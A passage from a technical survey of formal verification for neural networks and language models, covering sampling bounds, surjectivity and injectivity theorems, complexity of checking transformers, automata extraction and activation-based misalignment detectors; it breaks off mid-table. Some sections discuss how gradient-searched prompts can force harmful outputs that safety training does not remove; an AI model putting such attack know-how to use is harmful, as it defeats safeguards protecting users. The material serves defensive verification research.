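m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

samples, and in any case at least N. For ten bins and δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, this gives:

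| Smallest probability that counts, p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 |
| 0.01 | 528 |
| 0.001 | 5,296 |
| 0.000001 | about 5.3 million |

The theorem needs no assumptions about how the model works. Cheng and colleagues tested it 200 times on the formality of replies from Gemma3-4B and found that about 40 samples were enough, although the formula gives 104. However, one of their worked examples uses too few samples. For a toxicity score with N = 8, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, they give 2,204 samples instead of the formula's 5,073, apparently because they mixed logarithms of different bases. With 2,204 samples, the upper bound on the chance of missing a bin is 88 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

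Suppose one of ten bins contains replies that leak a password, and none of 528 sampled prompts causes a leak. The tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 100 prompts from the chosen distribution cause a leak. Cheng and colleagues call a target outside the sampled set "unreachable" at the chosen confidence level, but here the word means "rare under the chosen distribution of inputs". Even with the threshold set at one in a million, the test may miss leaks caused by one prompt in two million. A service that received a billion prompts from the same distribution would then see about 500 leaks.

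An adversary does not have to draw prompts from the distribution used in testing. If a tester draws ten-token prompts for Falcon-7B uniformly at random, the chance of drawing any particular one is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. Unless many other prompts have the same effect, random sampling will almost certainly miss a ten-token prompt that a gradient search can find. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of inputs.

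Their experimental results depended heavily on this choice. They asked three small models for stories of a given formality and told them after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. They counted a level of formality as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90 per cent of opening messages. With no examples in the request, none of the models covered the whole scale within five turns. When the request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

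In another test, Gemma3-4B did not meet the same standard when asked for an even or an odd number. Presumably some prompt would make it produce either kind of number from any of those openings. The failure gives a developer useful evidence that one template is unreliable, but it can't support a claim about all prompts.

### Networks that can produce any output

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask which parts of modern networks have this property when the input can be any list of numbers. Some settings of the weights always destroy it. If all the weights are zero, for example, a layer gives the same output for every input. They therefore call a component "almost always surjective" if exceptions occur only for a set of weights with zero volume, which training is very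 unlikely to hit. (The definition also lets a zero-volume set of outputs be missing.)

| Component | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers with ReLU, or with its smooth relative GELU | no |
| Standard attention | no |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | yes |
| Either kind of layer, with normalised input and its original input added back | yes |

The two-unit network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from the section on small networks shows how the first kind can fail, since y is never negative. But the last row describes how most current language models use their layers. Each layer computes

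g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is a normalisation step that rescales its input to a standard size, and f is the attention or the ordinary layers.

However large x is, the normalised input stays within a fixed range, so f can add only a limited amount. A one-dimensional example is g(x) = x + 3 sin x, where the added part lies between −3 and 3. This means g(7) is at most 7 + 3 = 10, and g(13) is at least 13 − 3 = 10. Because g has no jumps, it must equal 10 somewhere between x = 7 and x = 13. The same argument works for any target.

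In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a target y, they define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some bound M, so F maps a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself and has a fixed point x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Rearranging gives g(x*) = x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so the input x* produces the target.

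If each layer can produce any vector, so can a stack of them, because one can work backwards from the last layer to the first. Training can change which inputs lead to a harmful output, but it can't eliminate all such inputs.

Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for such inputs in GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025 and 25 strings of random words. For all 45, gradient descent found input vectors that made the model's last layer produce the chosen text, taking about ten seconds per token. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and could not have been trained on the articles, so Jiang and Haghtalab advise caution in treating a reproduced text as evidence that a model was trained on it, especially when the input is unusual.

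### From embeddings to tokens

The inputs in this experiment were embeddings, or lists of numbers, that need not belong to any token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a typed prompt has only that many possible embeddings at each position, while the theorem allows infinitely many. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results do not directly apply to ordinary prompts.

Generation creates a second gap, because every output position in the experiment had its own freely chosen input, whereas a chatbot's inputs include the tokens it has already generated. Jiang and Haghtalab analyse a simplified version in which the network's first output vector becomes its next input. Each layer adds only a limited amount to its input, so the second output vector lies within a fixed distance of the first. In this version, no prompt can produce a pair of vectors further apart than that, even if its embeddings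 can be chosen freely.

This does not rule out any particular text. A real model feeds back the embedding of the token it picked, not the output vector, and the vectors within the allowed distance may still be enough to produce every token. Jiang and Haghtalab do not claim that a non-surjective network is safe, since the outputs it cannot produce may all be harmless.

The theorem rules out one way of proving that no prompt leads to a bad output, which is to search all possible sequences of embeddings instead of only those that come from tokens. This would be a sound abstraction, because every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings. But if the layers have the usual design, some sequence of embeddings leads to each possible output vector of a forward pass, including any that the property forbids. A verifier would therefore always find a counterexample, which would give no reason to think that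 a real prompt could produce the same output.

A successful proof therefore has to use the fact that only certain embeddings occur. A verifier can restrict the inputs to small boxes around real embeddings, much as the safeNLP benchmark does for sentences. The theorem does not guarantee a counterexample inside these boxes. But with one box for each token in Falcon's vocabulary, covering every ten-token prompt again takes about 10⁴⁸ combinations of boxes.

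For robots, whose inputs are measurements rather than tokens, the gap may be narrower. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a robot controller that reads observations and its own earlier actions. They prove that almost any sequence of actions follows from some sequence of observations, but their proof allows observations outside a real sensor's limited range. An engineer who includes that range in the specification may still be able to prove that a dangerous action is unreachable.

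Jiang and Haghtalab caution that even when a suitable input exists, an attacker may find it infeasible to compute. Complexity theory addresses how hard such searches are in the worst case. The attacker also has to know the desired output. Someone who needs the full text of a dangerous recipe to find an input that reproduces it learns nothing new. This requirement is less of an obstacle if the attacker only has to force a few words of agreement and the model then supplies the rest, or if the desired output is a known path for a drone.

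Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not enough, and contrast such training with filters that check the output. A filter is not part of the network, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the filter blocks every text with a given property, the system as a whole cannot output those texts, even if the network can produce them.

### Different prompts, different states

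Later work looks at the vectors that real prompts produce. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same internal state at the last token. "Injective" in the title means that different inputs give different outputs. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps.

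Nikolaou and colleagues take two given prompts and treat the distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct weights for which the distance is positive, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability 1, and they show that this still holds after training by gradient descent.

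Tests on billions of pairs of prompts across six models also found no collisions. The proof does not cover models whose weights or activations have been rounded to a few levels. Two prompts always collide if they differ only in tokens that share the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues use this property to recover a prompt from the states at all its positions in one layer. Their algorithm tries tokens at the first position until one produces the known state there, keeps it, and moves on to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, it needs at most two million trials, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. If no token matches at some position, no prompt could have produced those states, so the procedure can also show that a sequence of internal states is unreachable.

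In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) apply this to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches none of these points. This holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that produces a match at one position, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

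The tests used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The recovery algorithm found the original prompt from ordinary activations every time, but failed at the first token on every steered sequence. Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a behaviour produced by steering is not evidence that a user could produce it with a prompt. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't show that the user can't. It concerns only exact matches to the steered state, and a token has the top score throughout a region of final states. A prompt that leads anywhere in that region produces the token under greedy decoding, however far its state is from the steered one. The test by Grivas and colleagues computes the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region, within fixed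 limits on the size of the states.

In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples in front of a request. With 32 or more, the model began to respond much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

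## Computational complexity and resource bounds

The prompt searches described so far either find a prompt or stop without an answer. Complexity theory studies whether a complete method, which always finds a prompt or proves that none exists, is possible and how much computation it would need. Most of the theorems concern whether a given network accepts any input. For a spam filter, "accept" could mean that the text contains a forbidden phrase and the filter lets it through. An accepted input is then a witness that the filter can fail, and a proof that none exists shows that the filter blocks every text containing a forbidden phrase.

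### Decidability and complexity classes

A problem is decidable if some program answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. The best-known undecidable problem concerns the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited memory tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt. Running a machine can't show that it will never halt, because a machine that is still going after a billion steps may halt later.

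Researchers usually prove that a problem is undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it. They show how to turn any Turing machine into an instance of the problem whose answer is "yes" exactly when the machine halts, so a program that solved the problem would also solve the halting problem.

Decidable problems differ in how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the written problem. Polynomial growth is like that of a fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential growth is like that of 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

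| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| NP | problems where a computer can check a witness for "yes" in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| NEXPTIME | like NP, but the witness and the checking time may be exponential |
| EXPSPACE | problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An NP-complete problem, such as exact verification of ReLU networks, probably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have none.

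### Transformer encoders

An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and returns a single result, without generating any text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, worked out how hard it is to decide whether an encoder accepts any input under various limits:

| Limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable |
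| Input of at most n tokens, with n written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| Input of at most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Every number has a fixed count of bits | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The first result uses a tiling puzzle, which specifies a set of tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, a first tile and a last tile. The first row has one tile, each later row has one more than the row before, and a solution may use as many rows as needed. Such puzzles can simulate a Turing machine if each row describes the tape at one step and the rules allow only the correct next row. Whether a puzzle has a solution is therefore undecidable.

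The encoder only has to check a solution to the puzzle, written out row by row. In the input ABCDEF, the rows are A, BC and DEF. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. The third layer has three attention heads, which attend to the previous tile, the next tile, and the tile in the same column of the next row. That last tile is two places ahead for B and C, and would be three places ahead for D. The fourth layer combines the checks. The encoder accepts exactly the correct solutions, so a program that could always determine whether an encoder accepts any input could also determine whether any given puzzle has a solution.

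Logarithmic precision doesn't help, because the encoder mainly has to represent positions, and the number of digits in a position grows only logarithmically with input length.

A length limit makes the problem decidable, since only finitely many inputs remain. The table gives NP when the limit is written in tally marks and NEXPTIME when it is written in binary. A limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. The check takes equally long in both cases, but complexity is measured relative to the length of the problem's description, which is shorter in binary. A large language model has billions of weights, so even a window of a million tokens is short compared with the description of the model, and NP is the more informative class.

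With fixed precision, the problem is decidable even for inputs of unlimited length. If the encoder's positional encoding is periodic, any accepted input beyond a certain exponential length can be shortened by removing a stretch of it and still be accepted, so only inputs up to that length need to be checked.

The proofs of undecidability and hardness use hardmax attention, in which a head attends only to the positions with the highest score. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether these proofs extend to softmax. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved undecidability for softmax encoders with only two attention layers and no information about word order. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. An encoder can count tokens and test an equation such as x² = 2y² + 1, where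 x is the number of a's and y the number of b's. This encoder accepts "aaabb", because 9 = 8 + 1. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, so no program can decide for every such encoder whether it accepts any text.

### Small networks with enormous witnesses

Even with fixed precision, the shortest input a transformer accepts can be extremely long. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each attention head picks the one position with the highest score, taking the leftmost or the rightmost if several tie. A head can also be restricted to earlier positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete.

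The proof starts with a network that accepts only texts that count in binary. With four bits, the text has to look like this:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

At each "#", a head finds the most recent earlier "#" and compares the numbers before the two. The later number is one higher if a single bit changes from 0 to 1, all the less significant bits change from 1 to 0, and the rest stay the same. Another head compares each letter with the previous one. The network also checks that the text starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, so it accepts nothing shorter than 96 symbols (16 blocks of six). With 20 bits, the shortest accepted text has about 23 million symbols, although the network needs only a few more parts for each extra bit.

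The second step uses these counts as column numbers in a tile puzzle with 2ⁿ columns and any number of rows. A head compares each tile with the one in the same column of the previous row by attending to the most recent earlier position with the same column number. A row can then describe a Turing machine with 2ⁿ memory cells. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that treats these cells as the digits of one binary number and counts from all zeros to all ones. The count takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, each with its own row, so the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, and testing every shorter text would not reveal that one exists. This minimum is about 4 billion symbols for n = 5 and 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10, while the size of the network grows only polynomially with n.

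The construction also limits what a verifier can gain by converting a network into an explicit transition system that reads one token at a time. If such a system accepts any text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than the system has states. A system equivalent to the network above therefore needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states. Checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts, for instance an original and its compressed version, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

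These networks are harder to check than fixed-precision encoders with a repeating position signal, for which witnesses of exponential length are enough. This is probably because the encoders' heads always look at the whole text, while the counter needs a head that finds the latest match before a given point. When every head looks only at earlier positions and takes the leftmost match, the complexity drops to NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact fixed-precision softmax transformers can be, so the doubly exponential bound may not apply to those transformers.

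### State-space models

A state-space model processes a text one token at a time and keeps a summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its old list by a factor and adds a term that depends on the new token. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study the problem of deciding whether such a model accepts any input. The problem is undecidable without limits, and NP-complete when the input length is limited and the limit is written in unary.

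This reduction uses a counter machine, which has two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The network's input lists the steps of a supposed run, and one layer computes a running total of the changes to each counter, so "raise, raise, lower" gives 1, 2, 1. Later layers check that each step follows the machine's rules and that a counter is zero whenever the run treats it as zero.

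Fixed precision matters more here than it does for transformers. Suppose the model has L layers, each with d numbers of b bits. If all these numbers are the same at two points in a text, the model treats everything that follows in the same way, so removing the text between those points doesn't change the result. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if the model accepts any text, it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) tokens. For a model with 48 layers and 1,000 16-bit numbers per layer, this is about 10^462,000 tokens. That is far too many to read, but a checker needs little memory because it can generate the text one token at a time and keep only the current numbers. The problem is PSPACE-complete for models whose multiplication factor can depend on the current token. A transformer can't be checked this way, because its attention heads may attend to any earlier token.

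### Transformers that write out their steps

A transformer that generates text can use its own output as working memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that transformers with position information are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The proof relies on hardmax attention, as do others that followed.

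*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result in its title with a transformer that simulates a counter machine by writing down each step. Attention averages over earlier tokens, so it can compare the number of "raise" and "lower" tokens in the text, which is enough to test whether a counter is at zero. For arbitrary inputs, the construction also needs information about the distance between tokens. Without it, this kind of transformer can't even recognise palindromes.

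It is therefore undecidable, for a family of such transformers, whether a given one will ever write a particular word. The theorem assumes that the text can grow without limit and that the network scales up its attention scores as the text gets longer.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use more realistic networks. Given a Turing machine and a time limit, they construct a transformer that simulates the machine up to that limit. The transformer's depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the limit, and a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the transformer can replace its chain of thought with a summary from time to time, its size depends on how much memory the machine uses rather than how long it runs.

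Weights that carry out a computation may exist without training ever finding them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search procedure. Models that summarised their notes solved very hard puzzles reliably. Models of the same size that kept one continuous chain failed once it passed a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but changing from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers hardly helped.

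### What the theorems imply for one trained model

The undecidability theorems don't apply to a single trained model with a fixed context window, because it has finitely many possible prompts. A program could in principle run them all and always return the right answer. This works even if the model generates text forever under greedy decoding, because once a full window repeats, everything after it repeats too. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so in practice the program would never finish.

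The hardness theorems concern the worst case in a family of networks as the networks grow. They show that any complete method will be slow for some networks in the family, and researchers designed the known examples to check tile puzzles or count in binary. The theorems don't establish whether trained networks are easy or hard to verify. A trained spam filter could be much easier than the designed examples, just as the networks that encode logical formulas proved manageable in the 2025 verification competition.

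With a length limit, the problem is in NP, so one could write it as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. Solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, but a model with 7 billion weights performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ additions and multiplications to read 1,000 tokens, and the formula would have to describe them all. If the answer is no, there may also be no short proof of it.

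Undecidability also does not rule out sound methods that sometimes return "unknown". Such a method can handle unlimited input lengths if the networks have enough structure.

### Verifying small transformer programs

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. A program counts the earlier positions with some property and compares the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, a program counts "[" and "]" at each position and notes a violation if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones. It accepts the text if there was no violation and the final counts are equal.

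*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for this language. The verifier translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and turns each count into a variable that the program updates at every token. An existing model checker, Kind2, then searches for a proof or a counterexample.

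A proof can cover texts of every length because it tracks a few counters instead of the whole text. Suppose we want to prove that the bracket program accepts only texts with an even number of brackets. The sum of its two counters always equals the number of brackets read so far, which is an inductive invariant. The program accepts only when the counters are equal, so the total number of brackets must be even.

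In one test, the tool searched for smaller programs equivalent to a given one, using Kind2 to check each candidate and feeding the counterexamples back into the search. It succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within a limit of 300 seconds. For each success, the checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total, over 4 to 27 rounds. In another test, the program had to fit examples and satisfy a partial specification, and the tool succeeded for 11 of the 18. The search for a program may have used up the time in the failed cases, so the failures don't necessarily mean that verification was too slow.

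It is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all, so Kind2 cannot settle every case. The larger limitation is that nobody has a practical way to extract such a program from an ordinary trained transformer. The tool learns its programs directly from examples, and its proofs cover those programs, not a neural network trained on the same task.

### Putting the resource limit into the property

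The limits so far all apply to the network or its input, but a specification can also contain a limit, as in "these two agents can reach the goal with at most three units of fuel, whatever the others do". Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, expresses claims about what a group of agents can bring about. In *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2018) study RB±ATL, an extension in which actions can use up or produce resources. A strategy has to stay within its resource limits at every step, so an agent can't use more than it has and make up the difference later.

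In one example, agent 1 can turn one unit of resource B into two units of resource A, and agent 2 can turn one unit of A back into one of B. Agent 1 performs the final action, which uses five units of A. Alone, agent 1 needs to start with three units of A and one of B. Together, the agents need only one unit of B. Each pair of conversions, one by each agent, gains them one unit of A, so they have five after agent 1's fourth conversion.

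Resource amounts can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many combinations of state and resources. The algorithm handles this by looking for loops. If a loop returns to the same state with more of one resource and no less of any other, the agents can repeat it any number of times, so the algorithm treats that resource as unlimited.

This makes model checking decidable but computationally hard. For ordinary ATL, model checking takes polynomial time when the agents see the whole state. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* that for RB±ATL the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow like 2^(2ⁿ). It is EXPSPACE-complete for a single agent, and takes at most exponential time if the number of resources is fixed. In *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, Alechina, Demri and Logan compute how much of each resource is enough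 to reach a goal, instead of testing one budget. This problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) considers a variant in which every action uses up at least one unit of a particular resource, such as time, so a finite budget also limits the number of actions.

These results assume that the agents can see the whole state. If they see only part of it but remember everything they have seen, model checking is undecidable even for ordinary ATL and a system with finitely many states. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, prove this with a game for three agents. One agent's choices determine which cell of a Turing machine's tape a run follows. The other two must keep the game out of an error state, but each sees only one bit. Runs for neighbouring cells can look identical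 to one of these two agents, who must then act the same way in both. The pair can therefore avoid the error state only by reproducing the machine's tape correctly, and they can do so forever exactly when the machine never halts.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that it is decidable when the agents' observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything the agents below it see. *Decidable Model Checking with Uniform Strategies* describes a resource-bounded logic in which agents use resources to communicate before each action, and model checking is also decidable for this logic.

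Limiting the agents' memory also makes the problem decidable. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that with a fixed limit on memory, checking an ATL property takes polynomial time given access to a solver for NP problems. If memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem is undecidable for three or more agents. A language model's context window sets a fixed limit, though an astronomically high one.

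## Finite models of hidden states

The text so far can serve as the state of a language model, but there are too many possible texts for a checker to list. Many of them presumably produce similar activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as it reads. Researchers have therefore tried to build smaller models from these activations. They sort the activations into groups, treat each group as one state, and analyse the resulting transition system or Markov chain. The choice of groups affects what the result implies about the real network.

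### Conditions for merging states

Merging states loses no relevant information if each group meets two conditions. The property must hold for all of its members or none, so a group can't contain both harmful and harmless states. And if one member can move to a given group in one step, every member must be able to. A grouping that meets both conditions is a bisimulation. In a Markov chain, the members must also have the same probability of moving to each group, and the merged chain then has exactly the same reachability probabilities as the original.

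As with any abstraction, a safety proof requires only that the merged model allow every step the real system can take.

Suppose a system starts in state A, moves to B, and then moves to a failure state F. Every run is A, B, F. Neither A nor B is a failure, so an engineer merges them into a group G. There are several ways to choose the steps out of G:

| Rule for steps out of G | Steps in the merged model | Is F reachable? |
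|---|---|---|
| Copy the steps of A | G to G | no |
| Count the steps in complete runs | G to G and G to F, probability ½ each | yes |
| Allow every real step | G to G and G to F | yes |

The rule in the top row makes a failure that happens on every run look impossible. Counting detects the failure but gets its timing wrong, giving it a probability of ½ at the first step when the real probability is 0. Counting would also miss the failure if the recorded runs stopped after one step.

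The merge fails because A can move only to G and B can move only to F. It also breaks the Markov property, because the next step depends on how long the run has been in G.

A natural rule for language models, merging prefixes with similar next-token probabilities, doesn't produce well-defined groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, prefixes that give "yes" probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 are similar, as are those at 0.55 and 0.60, but those at 0.50 and 0.60 are not. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) compares this kind of similarity, called a tolerance, with congruences, which divide prefixes into distinct groups such that two prefixes in the same group stay together when the same text is added to both. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines a congruence for language models with restricted output,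 where some next tokens have a probability of zero.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and stores information about what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract automata from recurrent networks by grouping hidden states.

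One early method, by Omlin and Giles in 1996, cut each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. It took the transitions of each cell from a single sampled state, which is the rule in the top row of the table above. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead let the groups change during the extraction. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from examples of its own choosing:

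1. L* runs the network on chosen texts, records which ones it accepts, and proposes a small automaton that fits the results.
2. The method builds another automaton from the network's hidden states, which at first all belong to one group.
3. It looks for a conflict between the two automata and runs the network on the texts concerned.
4. If the automaton from L* is wrong, L* receives the text as a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, the method splits a group whose members behave differently on some later text.
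5. It repeats this until the automata agree or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned random languages with a three-letter alphabet and ten states. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and they agreed with the networks on more than 99 per cent of random texts, even texts 1,000 letters long. The fixed grid did much worse on the same networks. Two intervals per dimension gave 2⁵⁰ cells for the smallest network, and after 1,000 seconds the automata extracted with the grid were still incomplete, often with over 60,000 states.

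The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. This counterexample is valid even though the extraction failed. The last complete automaton for this network had 134 states and was hardly better than chance at predicting what the network would accept.

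Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. In one experiment, the method produced a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) adds a model checker to this process. The model checker tests each automaton that L* proposes against a property, such as that the network accepts a document only if every opening tag has a later closing tag. If it finds an input on which the automaton violates the property, the method runs the network on that input. The input is a witness if the network also violates the property, and otherwise L* uses it to improve the automaton. A violation that passes through a loop in the automaton can point to a family of errors, because the loop can repeat any number of times.

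If the automaton satisfies the property, the checker still has to show that the network accepts nothing that the automaton rejects. Khmelnitsky and colleagues test this on random texts, so their "property satisfied" is a statistical result for a chosen distribution of texts. By default, every letter is equally likely, so the texts rarely look like real documents.

Recent work uses extraction to produce useful automata rather than to verify networks. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) describes a way to extract automata that rewrite words, for example from "run" to "runs". The method clusters the network's hidden states and splits any cluster in which the same symbol leads to different results. Training words alone would miss many transitions, so the method also runs the network on artificial words. The automata inflected 99 per cent of test words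 correctly in Chewa and 38 per cent in Tagalog. These figures measure how often the automata were correct, not how often they agreed with the network.

Ginn and colleagues made extraction easier by choosing the simplest kind of recurrent network and training it to behave more like an automaton. A developer who plans for extraction can do the same, but a verifier who receives a finished language model can't.

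### Clusters in language models

Transformers sometimes form states like those of an automaton. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports finding them in GPT-2 models of several sizes that had learned artificial tasks that require tracking a state. But good performance doesn't guarantee such states. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned two simple languages perfectly, and a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states in the models' activations. On another language, the best accuracy was 98.3 per cent, but the activations for different states were mixed together.

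In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) build finite models of larger language models without knowing in advance what the states should be. Llama-7B has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers, so each token produces 131,072 activations. LUNA compresses these to between 3 and 2,048 dimensions and divides the compressed space into grid cells or clusters, which serve as the states. It then counts the transitions between states in recorded texts to obtain a Markov chain. To detect false answers, it assigns each state the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it, and scores a new answer by averaging the values of the states it visits.

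Song and colleagues measured how well this separates normal from abnormal behaviour, such as false answers, faulty code or replies to manipulated inputs. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across ten combinations of task and model, the average AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. These averages include only settings where the chain's transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases, and in some tasks only a fifth of the 180 settings qualified. The highest single result was 0.90, on a set of 164 programming problems. This probably overstates how well the method would do on new problems, because it is the best of many settings on a small test.

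*PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar groups to detect false answers from models with 13 billion parameters. On the question set TruthfulQA, a plain Markov chain reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73. A hidden Markov model, which assumes that unobserved states lie behind the observed groups, reached 0.83 to 0.88. The improvement could mean that the groups alone lose relevant history, but it may have another cause, because the formula that scores new answers ignores how each hidden state depends on the previous one. In Song and colleagues' tests, the best settings all used plain chains.

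These scores show that the groups carry useful information about errors, but they don't show whether the chain's transition probabilities match those of the language model. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tests this more directly with small transformers and a process whose states are known. The process moves between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step, and the transformers see only the symbols. X sorted their activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and compared the transition probabilities. In the results below, 0 means a perfect match:

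| How much the symbols reveal | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Some | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed little, the clusters were no better than shuffled ones, although the networks' predictions were still close to the best possible. A network can therefore predict a process with four states very well without having four distinct internal states. When the symbols revealed a lot, an untrained network gave nearly the same match, so the structure came mostly from the input. Even then, the clusters were only approximately Markov, because the last two clusters predicted the next one slightly better than the last one alone did. X draws no conclusion about large language models from these results.

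### Latent reachability

Another approach keeps the activations as continuous numbers and learns which of them lead to failure. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) adapt this approach from robotics, where engineers work backwards from the failure states to find every state that will end in one. This set of states is called the backward reachable tube.

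Their state z is the output of a language model's 20th layer for the most recent token. They assume greedy decoding, so each text has only one continuation. A separate classifier estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is zero or negative for a failure. The value V of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the reply. It can be computed backwards from the last token:

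V(zₜ) = min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)).

Suppose a four-token reply becomes offensive at the third token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
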